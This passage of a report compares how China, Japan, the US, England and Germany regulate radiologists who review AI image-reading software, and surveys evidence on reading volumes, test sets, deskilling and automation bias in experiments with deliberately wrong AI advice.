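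It is unclear how strictly authorities enforced the AI rule while it applied. Draft rules from 广东省卫生健康委, Guangdong's health commission, show how one province planned in 2022 to supervise restricted techniques in general, but not whether inspectors ever checked a radiologist's AI training. Under the draft, the training centre or an outside body would examine trainees, hospitals would report every case to a national and provincial database, and local authorities would publish the names of hospitals using each technique. The national measures of 2018 would set the penalties.

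### What applies in China in 2026

Now that the 2017 specification is no longer in force, its six months of training, its examination and its requirement for two doctors do not apply nationally. Doctors still need a practising certificate, as they would without AI.

China's newest national document on the subject is an ethics guideline from August 2026, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*. A medical subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology published it. Under the guideline, AI must remain an aid, and a doctor must decide the final diagnosis and treatment based on professional knowledge and the patient's circumstances. Patients have a right to know AI's role in their care and its risks and limits.

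The guideline mainly covers research, including clinical trials and the step from research to practice. It is less clear how far it applies to a hospital that uses an approved product in routine care. It sets no training hours, case numbers or examination for the doctor. Both the 2017 rule and the 2026 guideline leave the final decision to a doctor, but only the 2017 rule required the doctor to show any preparation for working with AI. Other national or local rules may add duties.

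### Japan's responsible radiologist

Japan's scheme gives most of the work to one person in each hospital. The Japan Radiological Society, the radiologists' professional body, first issued it in 2021 and revised it in April 2025 as *人工知能技術を活用した放射線画像診断補助ソフトウェアの臨床使用に関する管理指針 第2版*. It applies to AI software that supports the reading of medical images and that needs careful management to work as intended.

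Each institution that uses such software must appoint a manager for its safety and accuracy, who must be a diagnostic radiologist certified by the society. The manager has to:

- keep a register of each product, its manufacturer, the departments and people using it, and its maintenance;
- tell users what the product is meant to detect, how well it performed in clinical tests and what warnings apply, and update them when this information changes;
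- set the hospital's procedure for using the software;
- train users before they start and regularly afterwards, and record who attended;
- take the society's own course once a year;
- check regularly that people use the software according to its instructions;
- survey users about problems roughly once a year;
- report regularly to the society on how the hospital uses the software.

Japan's scheme is better suited than China's to software that changes. Chinese doctors trained once, perhaps on a product that their hospital later replaced. A Japanese manager has to tell users when a product's official description changes, and can use regular training to explain a new version.

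In 2025, the society added advice that individual doctors should judge each of the software's results for themselves rather than routinely accept or reject them. It also said that a hospital that tells patients it uses AI should avoid raising excessive hopes and explain that the doctor makes the final decision and may disagree with the software. The first edition, 日本医学放射線学会's *人工知能技術を活用した放射線画像診断補助ソフトウェアの臨床使用に関する管理指針* (2021), did not include this advice.

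The guideline tells doctors to judge for themselves, but that instruction does not show whether they do. It does not require users to take an examination, and it does not call for managers to count overrides or find out how many AI errors readers catch. The yearly survey is useful for learning about slow software or frequent false alarms, which users notice, but it is a poor way to find missed cancers, because a radiologist who followed the software and overlooked a tumour doesn't know she has anything to report.

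Managers could fill this gap by comparing a sample of AI results with patients' later diagnoses. The guideline says it is desirable to teach users how the hospital checks the software's accuracy and to show them cases that call for caution. A manager with good records could draw those cases from the hospital's own mistakes, though using the manufacturer's material instead could still meet the guideline's training requirement.

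### How insurance fees support the guideline

The guideline is professional advice, but some hospitals have a financial reason to follow it. Japan's national insurance pays extra fees to hospitals that meet standards for managing medical imaging. It counts payments in points worth 10 yen each.

In 2022, the government raised the highest of these fees, then called fee 3, from 300 to 340 points and added safe management of AI to its conditions. In 2024, it renamed that fee "fee 4" and introduced a new fee 3 for hospitals with an emergency centre for critically ill patients. 日本医学放射線学会's *画像診断管理加算 1〜4* (2026) gives the points and staffing rules for that year.

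| Fee from 2024 | Points | Type of hospital | Full-time imaging doctors | AI management required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 175 | Hospital with a radiology department | At least 1 | No |
| 3 | 235 | Hospital with a critical care emergency centre | At least 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 340 | Designated advanced hospital | At least 6 | Yes |

Sources differ on whether fee 3 requires safe management of AI. The society's summary table mentions AI only under fee 4. But *日本医学放射線学会画像診断管理認証施設における放射線画像診断補助ソフトウエアの安全・運用管理の実際* (渡邉, 2024) reports that both fees require it, and reproduces a slide on the 2024 revision that lists it for both. The society's table outlines only the main conditions, so it probably left out the AI requirement for fee 3.

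To meet the condition, a hospital must follow the relevant society's guideline, and the person in charge must be a full-time doctor who works only in imaging. 渡邉, a radiologist at Shiga University of Medical Science, says this is the Japan Radiological Society's guideline. The fee therefore gives hospitals a financial reason to follow a guideline that would otherwise be only advice.

An advanced hospital that met every condition for fee 4 except AI management would not qualify for fee 3 either, and would presumably have to claim fee 2. It would lose 165 points, or 1,650 yen, on each claim. At 2,000 claims a month, it would lose 3.3 million yen a month, or nearly 40 million yen a year.

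To claim fees 2, 3 and 4, hospitals must also report at least 80% of CT, MRI and nuclear medicine scans by the next working day. Patients get their results sooner, but a department that is falling behind has a financial reason to read faster, and checking the software's output carefully takes time. The AI condition requires a manager and training but sets no minimum time for each reading.

A new fee schedule took effect in June 2026, so the 2024 amounts and conditions may have changed. Hospitals that wanted to claim from 1 June had to file by that date and pass an eligibility check, according to *令和８年度診療報酬改定に伴う施設基準の届出等について* (2026) from 東海北陸厚生局, a regional bureau of the health ministry. The 2026 revision also lets some hospitals count each doctors' clerical assistant as 1.2 people when reporting staffing levels, if most doctors and their clerical assistants use generative AI daily to prepare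 documents.

### Who is tested, and what a breach costs

The two schemes differ most in whom they hold to account.

| Question | China, 2017 to 2022 | Japan, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs special training? | Every doctor who uses the software, unless exempt | The manager every year, and users before they start and regularly afterwards |
| Who takes an examination on AI? | Every trainee | Nobody |
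| What does it cover? | The training centre decides | Not applicable |
| Who checks? | The training centre and health authorities | The manager, the radiological society and, for fees 3 and 4, a regional health bureau |
| What can a breach cost? | Penalties under national rules on medical techniques | The hospital's higher imaging fee |

In Japan, the manager must hold the society's board certification, but the guideline does not require other users to hold it. An emergency doctor who uses fracture software at night might have to attend only a training session. Unlike American and British breast screening, neither China's scheme nor Japan's sets a minimum number of readings a year.

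Japan's outside checks probably concern a hospital's arrangements more than its readers' performance. The society runs a certification scheme for the management of imaging AI and separate schemes for other aspects of imaging. In its 983-entry list of hospitals certified for MRI safety (日本医学放射線学会, 2021), the society states that it certified only the items that hospitals had declared. If certification for AI works the same way, it depends heavily on what hospitals report about themselves.

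China's scheme came closer to testing individuals, but it relied on one examination at the end of training. A doctor who passed in 2018 could have come to trust the software too much by 2021. The periodic assessments might have revealed this if authorities carried them out and looked separately at cases the software got wrong. Japan's regular training gives a hospital more chances to remind doctors of this danger, but reminding them doesn't test whether they rely too much on the software.

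Japan's financial incentive is also weakest where a reader may need the most help. A university hospital with six imaging doctors can lose millions of yen if it does not manage its AI properly. A small clinic where a family doctor uses software to read chest X-rays cannot meet the guideline if it has no radiologist to appoint as manager. But the clinic cannot earn fee 3 or 4 anyway, so it loses no imaging fee by ignoring the guideline.

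## Reading volumes and test sets in screening programmes

Screening programmes set unusually exact conditions for readers. Each reader must interpret a minimum number of images, and several programmes also test readers on cases with known answers. These rules are meant to maintain readers' own skill, which matters if a hospital expects them to correct software. But most of the rules were written when people did all the reading.

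### Rules for American mammogram readers

In the United States, the detailed rules come from regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992. The current text, in the eCFR's *Quality standards*, requires a physician to meet four conditions before reading mammograms independently:

- a state medical licence;
- certification from a board that the FDA accepts, or at least three months' formal training in mammography;
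- 60 hours of education in mammography, at least 15 of them in the previous three years;
- at least 240 readings under direct supervision in the previous six months.

Residents can complete the 240 readings in any six months of their last two years of training, if they then obtain board certification at the first opportunity. Once qualified, a physician needs at least 960 readings in 24 months, an average of 480 a year, and 15 continuing education credits in mammography in 36 months. Inspectors visit each clinic annually and can check the records.

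A physician who falls below 960 readings must stop reading independently. To resume, she must complete 240 supervised readings or enough to bring her total back to 960, whichever is fewer. Someone with 900 readings would need 60 more, and someone with 300 would need 240.

Anyone who starts to use a new method of producing mammograms, such as three-dimensional mammography, needs eight hours of training in it first. The reader and audit rules do not mention AI, so they allow a radiologist to start using new detection software without training.

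Each clinic must also audit its results at least once a year. It follows up every woman with a positive mammogram and works out three figures, both for each physician and for the clinic as a whole:

- the share of women with positive mammograms who receive a breast cancer diagnosis within a year;
- the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened;
- the share of screening mammograms that lead to a recall for more imaging.

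If the clinic learns that a woman it examined has cancer, it must review her previous mammograms. One physician at the clinic analyses the audit and tells colleagues their results. The regulations set no pass mark for any of the three figures, and the clinic decides whether to act on them.

The audit is a poor measure of a physician with few cases. If 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer, someone who reads 480 mammograms a year will see about three cancers, so finding two instead of three may just be bad luck. The audit also counts a cancer the same way whether the physician spotted it herself or the software flagged it.

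### Volume rules and regular tests in the NHS

England's breast screening programme sets a yearly minimum more than ten times as high. *Breast screening*, its guidance for readers, updated in September 2024, requires at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 screening mammograms. The rest can come from women with symptoms.

Each person must also be the first of the two readers in at least 1,500 cases, although a later passage of the same guidance gives 1,000. First readings measure a person's own judgement better, because second readers can often see the first opinion. Services can hide that opinion, but the guidance does not require them to.

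Once a year, readers compare their cancer detection and recall rates with the national averages. A reader who finds more cancers and recalls fewer women than average need not do anything. A reader who finds many cancers but also recalls many women should review the cases of the healthy women they recalled. In a few cases, poor results may lead to retraining at an accredited centre.

Every breast screening reader in the UK must also take a test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), which releases a set of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*). Each set mixes difficult cancers with normal images and harmless abnormalities. The organisers discourage trainees from taking the test because the cases are deliberately hard. Every year, the programme compares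 test results with results in real screening.

England's diabetic eye screening programme tests its graders more often. They look for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Graders must read at least 1,000 patients' image sets a year, or 500 if they are optometrists, according to *Diabetic eye screening: role descriptions*. The programme also offers a monthly test of 20 image sets. Regular graders, including consultant ophthalmologists, should complete at least ten of these tests a year under *Diabetic eye screening: participation in the grading test and training system* (2024).

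Under *Recovery Test Sets for Red Flagged Graders* (2016), a grader who scores 80% or lower for sensitivity should stop grading without supervision and receive targeted training.

Graders need to take many tests because the score from one short test can easily be misleading. Suppose half the image sets show disease and a grader's true sensitivity is 85%. She would have about a 46% chance of scoring 80% or lower on a single monthly test, but only about a 10% chance over ten tests. The programme tells managers not to rely on results from fewer than six tests. It also treats the scores as only one part of its checks, because they measure how someone grades in test conditions and not in everyday work.

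### Germany's tests and its rule on reading before the software

Germany approves breast screening readers individually. New readers first receive a time-limited permit, which requires the courses listed in an application form from KVMV (2023), the association of insurance doctors in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. They must also pass a test on a collection of screening mammograms, according to KVN, the equivalent body in Lower Saxony. To keep their approval, they must read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year.

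Germany's newer rules on lung cancer screening require both detection software and a qualified radiologist. The programme offers low-dose CT scans to people aged 50 to 75 who have smoked heavily for many years. Statutory health insurance has covered it since April 2026, according to KVBW's *Lungenkrebs-Screening*. The ordinance that permits it, which appears in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Verordnung über die Zulässigkeit der Anwendung der Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie zur Früherkennung von Lungenkrebs* (2024), fixes the order of reading:

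1. A radiologist reads the scan without the software.
2. The same radiologist reads it again with the software.
3. If she finds something that needs an early repeat scan or prompt investigation, a second radiologist independently does both readings.
4. The two radiologists then assess the scan together.

This order lets the radiologist form her own opinion before the software can influence it, but it also means the software saves her little or no time. The German environment ministry (BMUV) estimated in its *Bekanntmachung der Begründung zur Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024) that the first radiologist would need about five minutes for the two readings together. The ministry considered looser requirements for the programme but rejected them. Everyone who attends faces some radiation and a risk of false alarms, while only those with lung cancer can benefit.

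The first reader must be a specialist in radiology who has taken a lung screening course and read at least 200 chest CT scans in the year before she starts. She must then read 100 screening scans in her first year and 200 in each later year. The second reader needs twice as many and must work at a centre that specialises in lung cancer.

The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) sets the course content in its *Vorgaben der BÄK zu Fortbildungsmaßnahmen für Lungenkrebsfrüherkennungsuntersuchung mittels Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie* (2025). The basic course includes 60 practice cases, with feedback on anything the radiologist overlooked but no pass mark. A radiologist who later reads fewer cases than the yearly minimum must stop screening until she completes another course of at least 50 cases. She reads these cases without the software and then with it, and must reach 90% for both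 sensitivity and specificity.

The association does not specify whether the 90% applies to her reading before or after she uses the software. If it applies to her final answer, a weak reader could pass with the help of good software. The test is also short. If 20 of the 50 cases had suspicious findings, a radiologist with a true sensitivity of 80% would still have about a one in five chance of reaching the pass mark for sensitivity.

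Patients with a negative result get less protection. The ministry expected about 30% of scans to go to a second radiologist, so only one radiologist would read the other 70%. If she and the software both miss a tumour, nobody else checks the scan. Clinics must record how many people they examine and how many findings need follow-up, but the ordinance does not require them to record what the radiologist thought before she saw the software's marks. Without that record, an inspector would find it hard to tell whether the software had changed her mind or she had looked carefully without it.

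| Programme | Minimum volume | Test on cases with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| US mammography | 960 in 24 months | None in the federal reader rules |
| English breast screening | 5,000 a year | 60 cases, twice a year |
| English diabetic eye screening | 1,000 a year, or 500 for optometrists | 20 image sets, at least ten times a year |
| German breast screening | 5,000 a year | Required for approval |
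| German lung screening | After the first year, 200 a year for first readers and 400 for second readers | At least 50 cases, only after a shortfall in volume |

### Whether busy readers are better readers

The NHS minimum of 5,000 began as expert opinion, according to Cheung, Press and colleagues (2021) in *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*. They compared volume with performance for 759 English readers, who had examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women over three years. Their model gives these estimates for first readings:

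| Cases read per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

The busier readers recalled fewer healthy women but found about the same number of cancers. Someone who read 10,000 cases a year would recall 13 fewer women per 1,000 than someone who read 2,000.

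Results from other countries are mostly similar. Cheung and colleagues describe a study in Quebec in which radiologists who read at least 4,000 mammograms a year were 32% more accurate than those who read 500 to 999. Fewer false alarms explained the difference, and sensitivity hardly differed. In Norway, a study of 121 radiologists suggested that 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year was best. A Scottish study found no link between volume and performance, but it had only 37 readers.

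None of this proves that reading more images makes someone a better reader. Cheung and colleagues could not adjust for years of experience, and they point out that services may give more work to people who are already good. People who read more may also work in longer sessions, and there is some evidence that specificity improves during a session.

The English data also leave out interval cancers, so they cannot show how many cancers each reader missed in total. They do include cancers that the first reader missed and the other caught. Such misses were less common among busier readers, at 0.46 per 1,000 women for those reading 15,000 cases a year and 0.97 for those reading 2,000. The way services pair readers and settle disagreements could have distorted these figures.

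Reviewers of AI have to dismiss false alarms and find cancers, including ones the software has missed. This evidence suggests that high reading volume helps people dismiss false alarms, but it is much less clear that it helps them find cancers.

In the English study, radiographers working as advanced practitioners did not differ significantly from radiologists in recalls or cancers found. Consultant radiographers, who have further training, found as many cancers as radiologists but recalled somewhat more women.

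### Whether test scores predict real performance

PERFORMS scores predict performance in real screening only weakly. In *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, Chen, James and colleagues (2021) studied 536 English readers over three years. For each reader, they compared the number of cancers missed in the test with the number missed as first reader in real screening but found by the second reader. The correlation was 0.228, so differences in test results accounted for only about 5% of the variation in cancers missed in real screening.

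The true link between test scores and real screening performance may be stronger, because chance affects both measures. If a test set contains 20 cancers, missing one more lowers a reader's sensitivity by five percentage points. In real screening, a reader who does 1,500 first readings a year might miss only about one cancer that the second reader then finds. Even so, the researchers' conclusion that the test "accurately reflects" real performance seems too strong.

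Chen and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed cancers between the 452 people who did more than 1,500 first readings a year and the 84 who did not. The result was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064), and the second group was small, so volume could still have a modest effect.

A test like PERFORMS is probably better at identifying very poor readers than at ranking the rest. In *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025) identified 2.7% of participating readers in an international screening trial as outliers with extremely low cancer detection. Even a crude test is useful if it finds such readers before they read thousands more mammograms.

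Test results may also help predict which readers will improve. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (2024) followed 41 readers and found a correlation of 0.688 between their sensitivity on a test and the change in their real cancer detection rate. For specificity, the correlation was −0.528. One possible explanation is that readers who flagged images more readily went on to find more cancers but also raised more false alarms. These estimates are imprecise because the study included only 41 readers.

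### When software takes over some of the readings

AI can leave too few readings for every reader to reach the minimum. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year. Double reading requires 100,000 readings, enough for 20 people to read 5,000 each. If software replaces the second reader, 50,000 readings remain, enough for ten people, plus some extra arbitration work.

Keeping two readers for only the riskiest cases has nearly the same effect. In the MASAI trial, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning). In the example, that reduction would leave 56,000 readings, enough for 11 people.

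The programme could cut its 20 readers to 10 or 11, but many readers also examine recalled women and perform biopsies, so the clinics would lose staff too. If the programme kept all 20, each would read about 2,500 mammograms a year after the software replaced the second reader. That is half the NHS minimum but more than five times the American one.

The English estimates suggest that reading fewer cases might do only modest harm. Someone who reads 2,000 cases a year recalls about five more women per 1,000 than someone who reads 5,000, but finds as many cancers. However, the estimates compare different readers instead of following the same readers as their volume falls. They also come from 2014 to 2017, so they cannot show how much practice someone needs to correct modern AI.

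Under *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, one breast screening service may read images for another only if all its own readers still reach the yearly minimum. A programme could apply the same test before it gives readings to software. If the software replaced the first reader, the programme would also have to rewrite the rule on first readings, because nobody could then reach the required 1,500.

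A reading done with AI may not give as much practice as one done without it, but the American and English minimums count both equally. A radiologist who sees a low AI score and quickly agrees earns the same credit as one who searches the whole image. Germany's lung screening rule is stricter on this point because the radiologist has to read every scan without the software first.

Software can also change the mix of cases people see. Suppose it cleared half of the 50,000 women without human reading, and the other half included 290 of the 300 women with cancer. Someone who read 5,000 of the remaining cases would see about 58 cancers, compared with 30 before. That person would get more practice at recognising cancer but less at judging ordinary healthy breasts. A programme that used AI in this way might need separate minimums for cancers and normal cases.

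### Evidence that doctors lose unaided skill

Volume rules offer less protection if people can lose skill while still doing plenty of work. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with only the unaided ones from the three months after.

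Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (795 procedures). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (648 procedures). This is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth in relative terms. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

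Other explanations are harder to dismiss. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the two periods involved different patients. The centres also performed more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the fall.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive because they had got used to the software's help. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

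In a review of studies up to August 2026, Sánchez includes the colonoscopy result among the evidence that relying on AI can impair performance. Sánchez concludes that this evidence comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to radiology. In colonoscopy, the doctor has to steer the camera and look behind folds in the bowel, so less effort can mean that a growth never appears on the screen. A mammogram contains the same information however carefully someone looks at it. But both jobs involve long searches in which most of what people see is normal, and software could weaken the habit of searching in either.

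Breast screening programmes could use PERFORMS to measure whether readers' unaided performance falls after AI is introduced. If readers kept taking the test without AI, the organisers could compare average scores before and after each service installed the software, using services that had not yet installed it as a comparison group. One reader's result would be too imprecise, since missing two more of 20 cancers would lower her sensitivity by ten percentage points. A fall as large as the one in Poland should be visible in the average of several hundred readers, if the organisers reused some cases or matched the sets for difficulty.

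## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

A hospital seldom learns how its reviewers handle the software's mistakes, because the mistakes are uncommon and some take years to surface. To get around this, researchers give readers images with known answers, deliberately make some of the software's advice wrong, and count how often the readers accept the wrong advice. These experiments test the third premise, that a reviewer notices when the AI is wrong, much more directly than a reading quota or an unaided test does.

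### Wrong suggestions on 12 mammograms

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The system was a simulation, and the researchers had chosen its suggestions in advance. For each mammogram, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images, where a higher number generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

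| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They also rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

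The radiologists never read these mammograms without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The gap between the inexperienced group's scores, 79.7% with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones, therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the group would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly without AI, right suggestions raised its score by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If it would have rated 75% correctly, wrong suggestions account for about 55 points of the 60-point gap. The wrong suggestions were also shown with different mammograms from the right ones, so a difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

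The missing baseline also makes it hard to tell why experienced radiologists did better. They may have been more sceptical of the system, or they may have been better at assigning BI-RADS categories and so more confident in their own ratings.

A radiologist can choose the wrong category and still make the right decision about what happens next. Categories 1 and 2 both mean that the woman needs no further tests, while a move from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a repeat scan. The percentages show how strongly a suggestion can influence a radiologist's rating, but they cannot be converted into a number of missed cancers.

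### False alarms and missed cancers

To isolate the harm, the same person has to read the same image with and without the software. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, did this with nine radiologists in Munich. Each radiologist looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial product's marks and once without. The product had raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans and had made only correct marks on the other ten.

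In 19 of 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots, the three inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm when working alone. With the software, they were certain in only 7. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance, and the three most experienced stayed at 19. Most of the ratings that moved toward an aneurysm were for spots that the reader had confidently called normal when working alone, so the software influenced more than just doubtful cases.

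The same marks also helped the inexperienced readers a great deal. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the three readers had 36 chances to find one. They found about 25 without the software and all 36 with it. But they also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 false findings with the software, up from 9 without it. Many doctors would accept 12 more unnecessary scans to find about 11 more aneurysms, although in practice there would be far more false alarms per aneurysm than in this experiment.

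Kim and colleagues used these false alarms to test commission errors. They did not set out to include aneurysms that the software had missed, so their study provides little evidence about omission errors. Several comments from the readers suggest that omission errors should be tested separately. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, and they showed little concern about what it might have overlooked.

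Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how both kinds of error affected ten NHS breast screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software. The researchers chose many cases that the software had got wrong, rather than planting errors. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

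For the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. A typical reader would have found about ten of these 14 cancers without the software and five or six with it. The 39% is the error-catching rate in the formula given earlier. If it applied to a programme in which the software missed 16 cancers among 10,000 women, about ten would remain undetected after review, compared with about five at a rate of 71%.

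The false alarms had the opposite effect from the one in Munich. On those 14 cases, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI, so they recalled fewer healthy women even though the software had marked something. The software gave each mark a score, and the readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when working alone, but only two did with AI.

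A simpler explanation would account for both results. The readers always worked without AI first, and if they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The 26 cancers that the software marked correctly could help test this, because a general reluctance to recall should lower sensitivity for those too, while reliance on the software should raise it.

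Eye-tracking gives modest support to the idea that readers relied on the software. When viewing cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This 6% difference is too small to explain by itself the loss of almost half the detected cancers.

Helpful software also changes how readers search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the software marks the right place, but leaves less time to find a cancer elsewhere.

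### Whether experience protects reviewers

Inexperienced readers gain the most from good AI advice and usually lose the most from bad advice. In a chest X-ray study by Susanne Gaube's group in Munich, doctors in internal and emergency medicine improved significantly when AI annotated the images, while radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

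In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a sharp divide even among trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half the estimates were wrong by a wide margin.

Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers that the AI had called low or intermediate risk, they did so in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was correct. Wrong estimates had almost no effect on residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation and scored 90.7% with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

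The advanced residents had an easier task than a radiologist reading a mammogram, who first has to find the abnormality. The written report already described it, so the residents only had to notice that the description and the risk estimate disagreed.

That difference may explain why experience protected the senior readers in Munich and the advanced residents in Ankara but not the NHS readers. An expert can recognise that a marked spot is a harmless loop in a blood vessel and dismiss it. When the software marks nothing, expertise helps only if the reader keeps searching. This is a guess, because Taib and colleagues had no beginners for comparison, but it suggests that a hospital should not assume senior staff are safe from omission errors just because they handle false alarms well.

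### Advice from a person or a machine

Doctors also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label.

Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. Conventional double reading could have the same problem when the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, as often happens in the NHS. Still, hospitals have more reason to worry about software, because one product can give the same wrong advice to every reader in a screening programme, while a colleague influences only the cases they share.

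### Heat maps and other explanations

Manufacturers often add a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's result. It is meant to help reviewers notice when the software has relied on the wrong part of the image. Two experiments on mammograms produced different results on whether this works.

Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 examinations three times, with at least a month between rounds. They had no AI in the first round, AI in the second, and AI with heat maps in the third. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw a wrong recommendation before making their own decision followed it in 36.1% of cases. With heat maps, they followed it in 17.8%.

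The heat maps may have helped less than those figures suggest, because they always came in the last round, when the radiologists had already read every examination twice and had more time to learn that the AI was unreliable. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong recommendation were 44% lower with heat maps, compared with about 62% lower when calculated from the raw figures.

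The way the researchers created the errors could also have made the maps unusually useful. They altered the software's recommendation. If the map still came from the original analysis, the two could contradict each other, and a radiologist might have seen a brightly coloured mass beside a reassuring category. When software makes its own mistake, the map and the recommendation come from the same faulty analysis, so they are more likely to agree.

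*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) had a larger sample and assigned people to groups at random. Its 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. In one part of the study, some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heat map, and some could open both a heat map and a list of features such as the shape and density of a mass. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever explanations they had.

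In the other part, the researchers showed some radiologists a video about the failings of medical AI before they began. Others saw a video about its strengths, one covering both, or no video. The videos also made little difference, so a short warning about AI's failings is probably a weak defence.

In this experiment, a senior radiologist drew the explanatory heat maps by hand, and real ones could be more informative or more confusing. But because assignment was random, repeated practice cannot explain the result, so the experiment is better evidence on heat maps than the larger effect in Milan.

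### Reading before seeing the AI

Germany's lung screening rule requires radiologists to read each scan before they see the software's marks. The Milan experiment suggests this may not be enough to prevent errors when the software is wrong. When radiologists decided first, they changed a correct answer to match a wrong recommendation in 33.9% of the altered cases, close to the 36.1% in which they followed it when the AI came first.

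The comparison favours reading first less than it appears to, because the two figures measure slightly different things. Some of the radiologists who saw the AI's answer first would have made the same mistake without it, so 36.1% overstates the harm it caused. The figure for those who read first has no such overstatement, because it counts only radiologists who changed from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

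In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) also asked for opinions before showing the AI's output. The 40 radiographers and 54 students each looked at three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. After giving an opinion on each image, they saw a heat map. They then saw the software's diagnosis for the whole examination, with its percentage confidence, and could change their minds again. The software had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

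The feedback generally made participants more accurate, but not when the software was wrong. It also did not help students on X-rays that showed an abnormality. Forming an initial opinion therefore did not keep the software's errors out of participants' final answers.

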